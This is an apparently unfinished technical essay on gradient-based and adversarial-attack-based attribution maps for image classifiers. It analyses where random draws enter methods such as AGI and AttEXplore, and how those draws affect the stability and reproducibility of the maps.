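# Randomness in Adversarial Attacks and the Stability and Reproducibility of Attribution Maps

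## Attribution maps, adversarial attacks and what it means for a map to be stable

An attribution map is an array that scores each feature of a neural network's input by its contribution to the network's output. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and people usually view the map as a heatmap laid over the image. They use these maps to find out what a network relies on. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. An attribution map with high scores on the snow would reveal this.

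Some attribution methods compute the map with an adversarial attack, a procedure that changes an input slightly to change the model's prediction. The attack alters the image step by step until the prediction changes, and the method adds up the gradients along the way. Many attacks involve randomness, so a second run on the same image and network can follow a different path and attribute the prediction to different pixels. This is a problem for anyone who produces such explanations or judges them in a paper.

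### The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients

The simplest attribution map is the gradient $\partial f_c/\partial x$, where $f_c(x)$ is the network's score for class $c$ on the input $x$. For each input value, the gradient gives the rate at which the score rises or falls as that value changes. Simonyan and co-workers' version, as Wang and colleagues describe it, keeps the largest absolute value among the red, green and blue channels for each pixel of a colour image. Many papers call the result a saliency map. Computing it takes one pass of backpropagation and no random draws.

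A gradient describes the model only right at the input, so using it for attribution can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although the output depends entirely on it. A classifier's output can flatten in the same way when the classifier is already certain of its answer.

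Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects gradients along a line. The user picks a baseline $x'$, a reference input such as an all-black image, and the method moves in a straight line from there to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point inside the brackets moves from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient for pixel $i$ along this path, and the factor in front is the change in that pixel's value from baseline to input. In the one-variable example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½ and the change in $x$ is 2, so the credit for $x$ is 1, which is the function's whole rise.

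This holds in general. The credits add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. It also provides a check on the arithmetic, since a program can only sum the gradient at a finite number of points (they found 20 to 300 enough to come within 5%). But completeness is one equation, and an image has many thousands of unknowns, so infinitely many maps satisfy it. The choice of line and baseline determines which of them the method produces.

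There is a decent argument for the straight line. It is the simplest path, and it gives equal credit to two inputs that play the same role in the model and have equal values. The baseline is harder to defend. Sundararajan and colleagues want it to score near zero and convey a complete absence of signal. For images they recommend black, though they grant that an image of pure noise also conveys no signal. Pan, Li and Zhu (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, ask why black should then be preferred.

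The choice of baseline changes the map. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for every black pixel when the baseline is black. A blackbird's feathers then get no credit, however much the network relies on them. Pan and colleagues show a milder case, in which the body of an Indian elephant standing in shadow hardly appears in the heatmap. Other researchers have tried averaging over a black and a white baseline, or over training images. These fixes are sensible, but each adds another choice to the method.

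### The signed-gradient attack and its iterated forms

Research on fooling classifiers offered another starting point. An adversarial attack takes an input $x$, its true label $y$ and a loss $L(x; y)$, which is low when the model confidently predicts the right label and high when it doesn't. Training changes the model's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it.

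The change has to be small. The usual limit is that no pixel value may change by more than some $\epsilon$, and the set of all images within that limit is called the $\epsilon$-ball around $x$. If $\epsilon$ is large, the task becomes meaningless because, as *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training* (2023) notes, the altered image may be unrecognisable to humans or show something different.

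Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the basic attack, the fast gradient sign method. It takes a single step:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x; y)\big)$$

The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry and keeps only its sign, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by the full $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such small changes are enough because networks behave almost linearly and have very many inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, has 150,528 values. If a linear model's weights have an average absolute value of 0.01 and each input value moves by 0.007 in the direction of its weight's sign, the output rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. A step of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest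 bit of an 8-bit image, was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph in their experiment.

One big step uses a gradient that is only accurate near the start. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM), by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, takes $T$ small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, the paper that introduced an attack-based attribution method named AttEXplore++, write it roughly like this:

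$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big\{x^t + s\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t; y)\big)\Big\}, \qquad x^0 = x, \quad s = \epsilon/T$$

The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ returns any pixel that has passed the limit to the nearest allowed value. This never happens with steps of size $\epsilon/T$ and a per-pixel limit, because $T$ steps add up to at most $\epsilon$, but it does happen with larger steps. The sequence $x^0, x^1, \dots, x^T$ is the attack path. It generally bends because the gradient changes along the way and some pixels reverse direction.

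BIM is deterministic, so it follows the same path every time on the same image and network, apart from small differences in how hardware rounds numbers. Projected gradient descent (PGD), from Madry and co-workers, repeats the same step and projection but usually starts at a random point inside the $\epsilon$-ball instead of at $x$. This random start is enough to make two runs follow different paths.

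### Why an adversarial example took the place of the baseline

Pan and colleagues proposed to drop the hand-picked baseline and start from an adversarial example. Their method, Adversarial Gradient Integration, integrates along the attack path. The argument for it goes through the class probabilities. These add up to 1 for every input, so their gradients add up to zero, and for the true class $t$ this gives

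$$\nabla_x f^t(x) = -\sum_{i\neq t}\nabla_x f^i(x)$$

Raising the probability of "elephant" lowers the combined probability of all the other classes, so Pan and colleagues conclude that explaining why a model labels a picture "elephant" means explaining how it distinguishes the elephant from everything else. The natural baseline for that explanation is a nearly identical picture that the model no longer labels "elephant". Zhu and colleagues reach the same conclusion more directly. They argue that if the baseline always changes the model's output, then attribution is a search for the features that change the decision, and an adversarial attack already performs that search.

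The proposal solves the blackbird problem. An attack changes dark pixels as well as light ones, so no pixel loses its attribution just because it is black.

Sundararajan and colleagues warned against adversarial baselines. Their example was a photograph of something else, such as a microscope, with a tiny perturbation that brings its "elephant" score down to zero. A map computed from that baseline can contain traces of the altered microscope image. The warning doesn't apply directly to attack-based methods, because their attacks start from the input itself and stay close to it. But the credits then add up to $f(x) - f(x_{adv})$, so they account for what changes the decision near the input, and a pixel that matters a great deal to the score but is hard to exploit with a small change may get little credit. Zhu and colleagues raise this concern about Adversarial Gradient Integration, which they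 say may concentrate too much on sensitivity to small perturbations and miss features that are critical in normal inputs.

The claim that an adversarial example is "well-defined" also needs qualification. Pan and colleagues define it as the closest altered input that the model assigns to the target class, but a real attack stops at whichever such input it reaches rather than computing the closest. Which one it reaches depends on the step size, the target class and, in an attack like PGD, the random draws. The baseline therefore depends on these factors, even though the user no longer chooses it.

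### Insertion and deletion scores

To compare maps, most papers in this area use two scores from *RISE* (2018), a paper on explaining black-box models. The insertion score starts from a blank image, adds pixels in order from the highest attribution to the lowest, and records the model's output after each addition. The score is the area under the curve of these outputs, and higher is better. The deletion score starts from the full image and removes pixels in the same order, so lower is better. In *Supplementary material for "RISE"*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko compute the deletion score by setting the next pixels in the ranking to zero, running the model, and repeating until the image is empty. They then compute the area with the horizontal axis scaled to run from 0 to 1.

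Four pixels are enough to see how this works. Say that an invented model gives a class a score of 0.8 if pixel A or pixel B is lit (either will do), adds 0.1 if C is lit, and ignores D. All four are lit in the image, so the output is 0.9. Joining the points with straight lines gives these areas:

| Ranking in the map | Output as pixels go in | Insertion | Output as pixels come out | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
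| A, B, C, D | 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.36 |
| A, C, B, D | 0, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.54 |
| D, C, B, A | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 0.74 |

The backward ranking scores worst on both insertion and deletion, as it should. Of the top two rows, one scores better on insertion and the other on deletion. Once A is inserted, B adds nothing, so the insertion score is better when C comes next. In deletion, removing A has no effect until B is removed too.

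Researchers disagree about which score to trust when insertion and deletion conflict. Zhu and colleagues treat insertion as the main score, arguing that networks can react to removed pixels in the same odd way they react to adversarial perturbations, which makes deletion scores misleading. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion because it starts at the real image and stays near it for a while, whereas insertion starts far away, at an arbitrary black image. Insertion therefore makes the evaluation depend on a black baseline even when the attribution method no longer uses one. The choice of score can change which method ranks higher. On the Inception-v3 classifier, Zhu and colleagues report an insertion score of 0.5335 for AttEXplore++ against 0.2274 for Integrated Gradients, but Integrated Gradients does better on deletion, with 0.0265 against 0.0496.

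Both scores depend only on how each map ranks the pixels. If one map gives pixel A ten times the credit of pixel B and another gives A only slightly more than B, that difference doesn't affect the scores.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

When a paper describes a map as "stable" or "reliable", it may have any of several things in mind.

Run-to-run variation is the difference between maps made with different random draws for the same model, input and settings. Input sensitivity is how much the map changes when a slight change to the input leaves the prediction the same. Reproducibility means that other people, using their own runs and seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a program's sequence of random draws), get the same map within a stated tolerance or reach the same conclusion. Faithfulness is whether the map's values reflect what the model computes. It is the hardest of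 the four to define because, as Wang and colleagues admit, a feature's importance has no rigorous mathematical definition.

A map can do well on some of these and badly on others. For example, a method that gives every pixel the value 1, whatever the image and network, has no run-to-run variation or input sensitivity, and anyone can reproduce it, but its maps contain no information about the model. An edge detector is more dangerous because it outlines the objects in a picture, which looks like an explanation, but it doesn't use the network. Pan and colleagues, following earlier work by Adebayo and co-workers, test for this by replacing the trained weights with random ones. This should change a faithful map a lot, but it leaves an edge map unchanged.

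The plain gradient of $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ drops from 1 at $x = 0.99$ to 0 at $x = 1.01$, while the output only rises from 0.99 to 1. The calculation involves no randomness, so the run-to-run variation is zero, yet the input sensitivity is about as bad as it can get. Integrated Gradients with baseline 0 does much better on this function, since its attribution only changes from 0.99 to 1. However, Lundstrom and colleagues identify a common class of functions for which no fixed bound limits how fast an Integrated Gradients map can change as the input changes. The plain gradient is also perfectly faithful to the local slope, which really does jump at $x = 1$. Some input sensitivity may therefore belong to the model, and a method that hid it would be worse.

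The opposite combination requires randomness. In the four-pixel model, A and B can each account for the 0.8 alone. Suppose a method tosses a coin and gives the full 0.8 to A on heads and to B on tails. The map then varies greatly from run to run, although neither version is absurd and each adds up to the right total. Changing the image so slightly that the same pixels still count as lit doesn't affect the coin, so the expected map, meaning the average over all possible draws, still gives A and B 0.4 each. The insertion and deletion scores don't reflect the variation between runs, because swapping A and B in the ranking leaves both scores unchanged.

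In the coin example, fixing the seed in the code makes the result repeatable, because the program returns the same map whenever someone reruns it on the same set-up. But a second laboratory using its own seed gets the other map half the time, so a conclusion such as "the model relies on A" is not reproducible. If both laboratories average a thousand tosses instead, each will almost certainly give A an attribution between 0.37 and 0.43, so their maps will agree within a small tolerance but won't be identical.

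Reproducibility can also fail when nothing is random. If a paper shows an Integrated Gradients map without stating the baseline, a reader who uses white where the original used black will get a different map. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this kind depends on such choices and that a heatmap is meaningful only together with them. They also cite Krishna and co-workers, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Some apparent irreproducibility between two papers may therefore come from their using different attribution methods.

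### Three claims about randomness

Zhu and colleagues make three claims about what random attacks do to attribution maps, all within one paragraph of the AttEXplore++ paper:

- Randomness may lead to different attack paths for the same input in different experiments, and this affects the stability of the attribution results.
- Randomness may harm reproducibility and make results difficult to replicate.
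- Excessive randomness may make attribution results "overly sensitive to input perturbations" and so weaken the robustness of the explanations.

The paper hedges each claim with "may", and the paragraph offers no derivation or measurement. The paper does contain a small test with three random seeds, but it compares insertion and deletion scores, not the maps themselves. The claims therefore still need testing, and some are more plausible than others.

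Random attacks can take different paths almost by construction, but how much the map changes as a result is still an open question. The claim about reproducibility depends on what people publish, since replicating a single map from one seed is very different from replicating an average over many runs. The claim about sensitivity is the most doubtful, because it infers that a map is sensitive to the input from the fact that it varies by chance, and the cases above show that either can occur without the other. It could still hold for particular attacks, but someone would have to show how the random draws make the map react more strongly to a change in the image, and rule out that the measured change was only chance.

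There is also some tension between the introduction's statement that an appropriate level of randomness improves the stability of attribution methods and the later paragraph's warning about excessive randomness. The paper does not specify the level at which randomness becomes excessive.

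## Computing a map along an attack path, and where chance enters

Attack-based attribution rests on one operation. At each step of the attack, the program multiplies every pixel's change by a gradient for that pixel and adds the product to a running total. For an attack path $x^0, x^1, \dots, x^T$, the finished map is

$$A = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Delta x^t \odot g^t, \qquad \Delta x^t = x^{t+1} - x^t$$

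Here $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $g^t$ is the gradient used to assign credit at step $t$. Integrated Gradients fits the same formula, with equal steps along a straight line. The designer of an attack-based method chooses where the path starts, which way each step goes, which gradient assigns credit and how many paths to add up. Any of these choices can involve a random draw.

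### Adversarial Gradient Integration, line by line

In Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), Pan and colleagues run a separate attack towards each of several false classes. Let $c$ be the true class, $b$ one of the false classes, and $f_c$ and $f_b$ the probabilities that the network gives them. The path starts at the original image, so $x^0 = x$, and the program repeats these operations:

1. Take the gradient of $f_b$ at the current image and keep only its signs. With step size $s$, the step is $d^t = s\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x f_b(x^t)\big)$, which moves every pixel value by $s$ in the direction that raises the false class's probability.
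2. Take the gradient of $f_c$ at the same image and add $-\nabla_x f_c(x^t)\odot d^t$ to the map for class $b$.
3. Move to $x^{t+1} = x^t + d^t$.
4. Stop if the network now ranks $b$ first, or if the number of steps has reached its maximum.

The minus sign in the second operation turns a fall in the true class's probability into positive credit. Suppose two pixel values have false-class gradients of −0.3 and 0.2 and true-class gradients of 0.8 and −0.1. With $s = 0.05$, the first value falls by 0.05 and the second rises by 0.05, so they receive credits of 0.04 and 0.005. The credits sum to 0.045, which is an accurate estimate of the fall in the true class's probability as long as the gradient doesn't change much within the step.

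The attack stops only when the network predicts the target class or the step limit is reached. On its way from "elephant" to "microscope", the image may pass through a region that the network labels as a third class, and the program keeps stepping and adding credit there. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *AttEXplore* that crossing other classes' boundaries adds unnecessary steps to the attack and biases the path. A path can also get stuck at a local maximum of $f_b$ and never reach class $b$. The step limit then ends it, and its credits still count toward the total. Pan and colleagues used a step size of 0.05 and at most 20 steps. Their algorithm has no $\epsilon$-ball, so the only bound on how much a pixel value can change is 20 × 0.05, or 1, in the network's input units.

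Pan and colleagues follow the gradient instead of a straight line through pixel space because a classifier's last layer is usually linear in the learned features that the penultimate layer computes from the image. The last layer's gradient with respect to those features is therefore constant, so steepest ascent in feature space follows a straight line, the shortest path between two points. They argue that backpropagation then gives the matching curve in pixel space.

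The second half of this argument doesn't show that the AGI path is the shortest one in feature space, though that path is still a sensible route to an adversarial example. Let $w$ be the constant gradient in feature space and $J$ the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. Steepest ascent in pixel space moves the image along $J^\top w$, which moves the features along $JJ^\top w$. This direction is parallel to $w$ only in special cases. Pan and colleagues also take the sign of the gradient to get past local maxima more easily, which changes the direction again.

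So far the procedure involves no random draws. Pan and colleagues modelled their implementation on PGD, but their published algorithm starts at the image rather than at a random point near it. The map for a given false class is therefore the same every time.

### Twenty false classes out of 999

The randomness in AGI comes from the choice of false classes. When there are only a few classes, Pan and colleagues add up the maps for all the false ones. They ran their experiments on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. They considered the 999 false classes for each picture too many to compute, so they draw 20 at random and add up the maps for those.

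Two runs will mostly use different classes. If each run draws 20 different classes out of 999, independently of the other run, the expected number of shared classes is

$$\frac{20 \times 20}{999} \approx 0.40$$

and the probability that they share none at all is

$$\binom{979}{20}\bigg/\binom{999}{20} \approx 0.66$$

About two thirds of pairs of runs therefore have no false class in common, 28% have exactly one, and about 6% have two or more. Increasing the sample size raises the overlap slowly, since the expected fraction of classes in common is the sample size divided by 999. Each run would have to use about 500 classes for two runs to have half of them in common on average.

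Whether this matters depends on how much the maps for different false classes differ. In an example from Pan and colleagues, AGI highlights only the koala when separating it from toilet tissue, but also highlights part of the tree trunk when separating it from a polecat. They suggest this may be because polecats don't live on trees. A run that draws several ground-dwelling animals could then assign the trunk higher attribution than a run that draws mostly household objects.

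They defend sampling on the grounds that many false classes differ from the true class in similar ways. A cat, for instance, differs from a Labrador in much the same way as it differs from a shepherd dog. They report that the combined map changes little once the sample is large enough, though they judge this from example heatmaps and from insertion and deletion scores. The argument is plausible, but the overlap count shows how much agreement between runs depends on it. Two runs that use entirely different classes can agree only if different classes produce similar totals.

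AGI's randomness is also unusual because it comes from drawing from a finite list, so a user can remove it by using the whole list. Pan and colleagues needed about 15 seconds per image for 20 classes on an Nvidia GTX 1080 graphics card. At that rate, all 999 would take about twelve and a half minutes. The paths are independent, and running them in parallel cut the time for 20 classes to under one second. The full calculation is therefore feasible for a handful of important images.

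Using a fixed list of classes takes less computation. A program that always takes every fiftieth class, for example, compares each picture with the same classes in every run and is deterministic, even though the published method is random. The difference may be only the line of code that builds the list, so it is worth checking that line in an AGI implementation before describing its maps as random or deterministic. The choice of classes in a fixed list is just as arbitrary, but it doesn't change between runs. Pan and colleagues suggest selecting classes by their meaning, which might reduce the number needed, but they didn't try it because random selection already gave promising results.

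### AttEXplore: noise at every step

Zhu, Chen and colleagues wanted a path that depends less on the quirks of one network's decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted class changes. Training determines the exact position of this surface poorly because most training images lie far from it. The researchers therefore used transferable attacks, which aim to produce altered images that fool other networks as well as the one under attack. Such an image has to cross many slightly different boundaries, and they expect the path towards it to reveal features that matter more generally.

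Changing the network's weights would directly give slightly different boundaries, but the explanation would no longer be about the original network. Zhu, Chen and colleagues change the input instead and justify this with a linear model. With weights (1, 2) and inputs (3, 4), the output is 11, and setting either the first input or the first weight to zero gives 8. The two changes are exactly equivalent in that model. But a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in the image, so changing one pixel doesn't correspond to changing any one weight. Zhu, Chen and colleagues say only that the two kinds of change are consistent "to some extent".

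At each step, their method makes $N$ noisy copies of the current image:

$$x^t_n = \mathrm{IDCT}\Big(\mathrm{DCT}\big(x^t + \mathcal{N}(0,1)\cdot\tfrac{\epsilon}{255}\big) * \mathcal{N}(1,\sigma)\Big), \qquad n = 1,\dots,N$$

The program first adds Gaussian noise to the pixels. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) then rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns, with coarse waves for the broad shapes and fine waves for edges and texture. The program multiplies the strength of these waves by random numbers centred on 1, and the inverse transform (IDCT) turns the result back into an image. Next, it averages the gradient of the loss over the copies, takes a signed step and adds up the credit:

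$$\bar g^t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla_x L(x^t_n; y), \qquad \Delta x^t = \eta\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\bar g^t), \qquad A = \sum_t \Delta x^t \odot \bar g^t$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The attack has no target class and only raises the loss for the original label, so there is one path per image. Zhu, Chen and colleagues used 20 copies and 10 steps.

The same averaged gradient decides the direction of the step and supplies the credit. Since any number times its own sign is its absolute value, the formula simplifies to

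$$A = \eta\sum_t |\bar g^t|$$

Because of the absolute value, no pixel can receive negative credit. Negative values are possible in AGI, where one class sets the direction and another supplies the credit. If a pixel's average gradient over all possible noise is zero, its average over 20 noisy copies will still be slightly above or below zero, and the absolute value turns either result into positive credit. Noise therefore adds a small positive amount to such pixels in every run, and averaging many finished maps doesn't remove it.

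Zhu, Chen and colleagues derive their formula from the change in the loss along the path, using the gradient at $x^t$. With that gradient, the credits would add up to $L(x^T) - L(x^0)$, apart from the error of treating the loss as linear within each step. The random version of the method instead uses the average gradient over noisy copies, so its credits need not add up to the change in the loss, even with very small steps.

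If the program draws a separate number for every pixel value and every wave, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels needs about 301,000 random numbers per copy and about 60 million for the whole map. AGI draws only 20 class labels. These counts are a poor guide to which method varies more from run to run, because drawing one different label, such as koala instead of polecat, can redirect a whole path, while millions of small draws partly cancel in the average.

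Anyone who reimplements AttEXplore from the paper has to work out what the noise settings mean, because the published values don't fit the equation:

- The parameter list gives $\epsilon$ as 48/255, and the equation divides $\epsilon$ by 255 again. Taken literally, the pixel noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.0007 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than a fifth of the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store. The paper's own tests of this setting list $\epsilon$ as plain numbers from 8 to 48, so one of the two divisions is probably a slip.
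- The list gives $\sigma$ as 16. A random multiplier with mean 1 and standard deviation 16 is negative almost half the time and usually far from 1, which would scramble the image. Perhaps 16 is the size of the pixel noise on a scale from 0 to 255.
- The list contains a "mask control parameter" $\rho$ of 0.5 and a momentum of 1.0, and neither appears in the equations. If $\rho$ sets the spread of the multipliers, 0.5 would be a much more reasonable value than 16.

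Depending on the reading, the amount of randomness differs by orders of magnitude. The released code is a better guide here than the equation.

FAMPE, a later method introduced in *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025), keeps the same design. It divides the waves into a coarse and a fine band and draws separate random multipliers for each. A weight $\alpha$ scales the coarse band and $1-\alpha$ scales the fine band. The program places the border between the bands where the coarse band holds 90% of the image's spectral energy (leaving out its constant part), so the border involves no chance. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes the fine detail from every copy but leaves the coarse band as noisy as before, so $\alpha$ can't be used to turn off the randomness. Yavari and colleagues also restate the AttEXplore equation and list the same values for $\epsilon$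 and $\sigma$, so their paper has the same ambiguity.

### AttEXplore+: other attacks in the same place

Zhu, Chen and colleagues had already tried replacing their noisy gradient with gradients from six other attacks. Zhu and colleagues built AttEXplore+ around this idea. The framework keeps the accumulation formula and takes $g^t$ from any attack that computes gradients. Its AttEXplore++ version uses the attack they judged best for each network.

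Some of these attacks involve no chance. BIM, the iterated signed-gradient attack, is one. The Momentum Iterative Method (MIM) adds a fraction of the previous direction to each new gradient:

$$g^{t+1} = \mu\, g^t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^t; y)}{\lVert\nabla_x L(x^t; y)\rVert_1}$$

Dividing by the sum of the gradient's absolute values puts all steps on the same scale, and the factor $\mu$ determines how much of the earlier direction is kept. A variant called MIG replaces MIM's plain gradient with an Integrated Gradients map. Neither formula contains a random number, but MIG needs a baseline for Integrated Gradients, a hand-picked reference input that attack-based attribution was meant to make unnecessary.

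The other attacks also draw random numbers. The Diverse Input Method (DIM) randomly rescales and crops the image before computing the gradient. The Structure Invariant Attack (SIA) applies random transformations that preserve the image's structure. The Gradient Relevance Attack (GRA) samples points near the current image and uses their gradients together with the image's own. GRA builds on the momentum method and adds a "decay indicator", which adjusts the step size when pixel changes keep switching sign (*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack*, 2023).

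Two attacks are harder to classify as random or deterministic, because the AttEXplore++ paper describes them inconsistently. The formula for SI-NIM averages gradients over several rescaled copies of the image and has no noise term, but according to the text, the attack adds noise at each iteration. The formula for the Translation-Invariant Method (TIM) averages the gradient over shifted copies. AttEXplore++ describes this in one passage as a convolution of the gradient, a fixed calculation that accounts for all the shifts at once, but in another it lists TIM among the methods with a random component. TIM is random if the program samples the shifts instead of using a fixed convolution.

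In AttEXplore++, Zhu and colleagues use MIG for two networks, Inception-v3 and ViT-B/16, and GRA for three others, ResNet-50, VGG16 and MaxViT-T. Going by the formulas, the method varies from run to run only with GRA. Reporting that AttEXplore++ is stable across random seeds therefore adds no information about the MIG version, which uses no random numbers.

### Five kinds of random draw

Each random draw in these methods belongs to one of five kinds:

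| Random draw | Methods that use it | Controlling parameter | When it acts | How to switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | PGD | $\epsilon$, the size of the region around the image | Once per path | Start at the image, which gives BIM |
| Resizing, shifting or other transformations | DIM, SIA, and TIM if it samples shifts | Diversity probability for DIM and TIM; type and number of transformations for SIA | Every step | Set the probability to 0; leave out the transformations; use a fixed convolution in TIM |
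| Noise on the input | AttEXplore, FAMPE, FSPS | $\epsilon$, $\sigma$ and $\rho$ for its size; $N$ for the number of copies | Every step, for each copy | Set the pixel noise to 0 and all multipliers to their mean |
| Neighbouring points | GRA | $\beta$, which scales the size of the neighbourhood | Every step | Set $\beta$ to 0 |
| False classes | AGI | The number of classes | Once per map | Use a fixed list or all classes |

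FSPS is an attack that searches in the frequency domain. According to Zhu and colleagues, $\rho$ and $\sigma$ control its noise, as they do in AttEXplore.

The random start is the easiest kind of randomness to find in a program. As is usual, the attack code in *ViTViz*, a small tool that records a network's attention during an attack, adds a uniform random number between −eps and +eps to each pixel value before the loop begins, then clips the result to the valid range. This random start is drawn once, and everything after it follows from the gradients, although Zhu and colleagues write that the initial perturbation and the step size may introduce randomness during each iteration. If the program begins adding up credit at the random starting point, the credits cover only the change from there to the adversarial example, and no pixel gets credit for the jump from the original image to the starting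 point. An implementation can avoid this by counting the jump as the first step.

In the original DIM attack, the diversity probability is the chance that the image is randomly resized at each step. At 0.5, the default Zhu and colleagues used, the network receives a transformed image in about half the steps and the ordinary one in the rest. The AttEXplore++ paper abbreviates the parameter as DP but describes it as Gaussian noise added to the gradient "to enhance privacy protection". It seems to have confused the diversity probability with differential privacy, a technique with the same initials that protects personal data by adding noise. The values in the experiments (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8) make sense only as probabilities.

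The parameter $\beta$ in GRA has a similar problem. In the paper's table of attacks, $\beta$ sets the range for neighbouring points, whose offsets from the current image come from a uniform distribution between $-\beta\epsilon$ and $+\beta\epsilon$ in each dimension. Elsewhere the paper describes $\beta$ as a step size for gradient descent. Only the first description explains how $\beta$ introduces chance and fits the name "noise amplitude", which the paper uses in its experiments. With the paper's settings of $\beta = 4$ and $\epsilon = 16$ on the 0–255 scale, a neighbour's pixel values can differ from the current image's by up to 64, a quarter of the full range, while the attack itself may only move a pixel by 16. GRA thus collects gradients from images well outside the region that the attack path can reach, which is rather far for a method that is supposed to explain one prediction. With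 $\beta = 0$, all the neighbours coincide with the current image, and GRA reduces to the momentum method with a decay indicator.

Increasing the number of copies $N$ in AttEXplore reduces the randomness, but no finite $N$ removes it. More copies bring $\bar g^t$ closer to its average over all possible noise. Its random variation shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so 20 copies leave about 22% of the variation of a single copy. Setting the pixel noise to zero and all the multipliers to 1 does remove the randomness, because all $N$ copies are then identical. The method then becomes BIM with a sum of absolute gradients.

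Switching off a random draw usually changes what the method computes. In AttEXplore, DIM, SIA and GRA, the noise is meant to make the gradient represent a neighbourhood of the image, so removing it produces a different map rather than a cleaner version of the same one. AGI is an exception, because Pan and colleagues sample classes only to save time when approximating the calculation over all 999. PGD is less clear, since starting at the image instead of a random point gives BIM, which people use in its own right.

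A method counts as deterministic here only if it uses no random numbers. Fixing the seed of a random method makes its result repeatable, but the result can still depend on which seed was chosen.

### Which methods are deterministic

Some attribution methods that don't use attacks also involve randomness. SmoothGrad, an older method, averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and Expected Gradients averages over sampled baselines. A method can also follow an attack path without being random, as the BIM version of AttEXplore+ does.

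Several other methods explore the decision boundary, and whether chance enters depends on how they search. Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG) looks for a point on the boundary and then integrates along a straight line, so any randomness comes from the search, not the line. *MFABA* (2023) explores the boundary with a second-order approximation of the loss and comes in a "sharp" and a "smooth" version. Iterative Search Attribution (ISA) introduces scaling parameters into an iterative process so that features gain importance gradually, and Local Attribution combines adversarial attacks with exploration of the space near the input. *Self Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (Henry, 2026) presents SIGMA, which needs no reference input and follows the decision boundary to find the features responsible for a collapse in the network's confidence. A search that starts at the image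 and follows its gradient gives the same map every time, but the map can change between runs if the search starts at a random point, adds noise or samples nearby images. The same method can therefore be repeatable in one program and not in another if the two use different attacks for the search.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) also changes the path, but without an attack. It uses singular value decomposition, which breaks an image into a ranked series of simple patterns, and adds the dominant patterns first. The decomposition is a fixed calculation, so building the path requires no random draws, though it still requires a baseline.

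The table below sorts the methods by the random draws in their published algorithms. "Deterministic" means the model, image and stated settings determine the map, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

| Method | How it makes the path | Random draws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Straight line from a baseline | None | Deterministic |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | From a baseline, dominant patterns first | None in the construction of the path | Deterministic |
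| AGI | Signed steps towards each sampled false class | Classes, once per map | Random; deterministic with a fixed list or all classes |
| AttEXplore | Signed steps along a gradient averaged over noisy copies | Pixel noise and wave multipliers, every step | Random |
| FAMPE | As AttEXplore, with separate coarse and fine bands | Pixel noise and wave multipliers, every step | Random |
| AttEXplore+ with BIM, MIM or MIG | Signed steps, with momentum in MIM and MIG | None in the formulas | Deterministic |
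| AttEXplore+ with PGD | Signed steps from a random point | Starting point, once | Random |
| AttEXplore+ with DIM, SIA or GRA | Signed steps along gradients of transformed or neighbouring images | Transformations or neighbours, every step | Random |
| AttEXplore+ with TIM or SI-NIM | Signed steps along gradients of shifted or rescaled images | Descriptions conflict | Depends on the program |
| AttEXplore++ | MIG or GRA, depending on the network | None with MIG; neighbours with GRA | Deterministic on Inception-v3 and ViT-B/16; random on ResNet-50, VGG16 and MaxViT-T |
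| BIG, MFABA, ISA, Local Attribution, SIGMA | Search near the decision boundary or the input | Any that the search uses | Depends on the search |

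## Why different paths give the same input different maps

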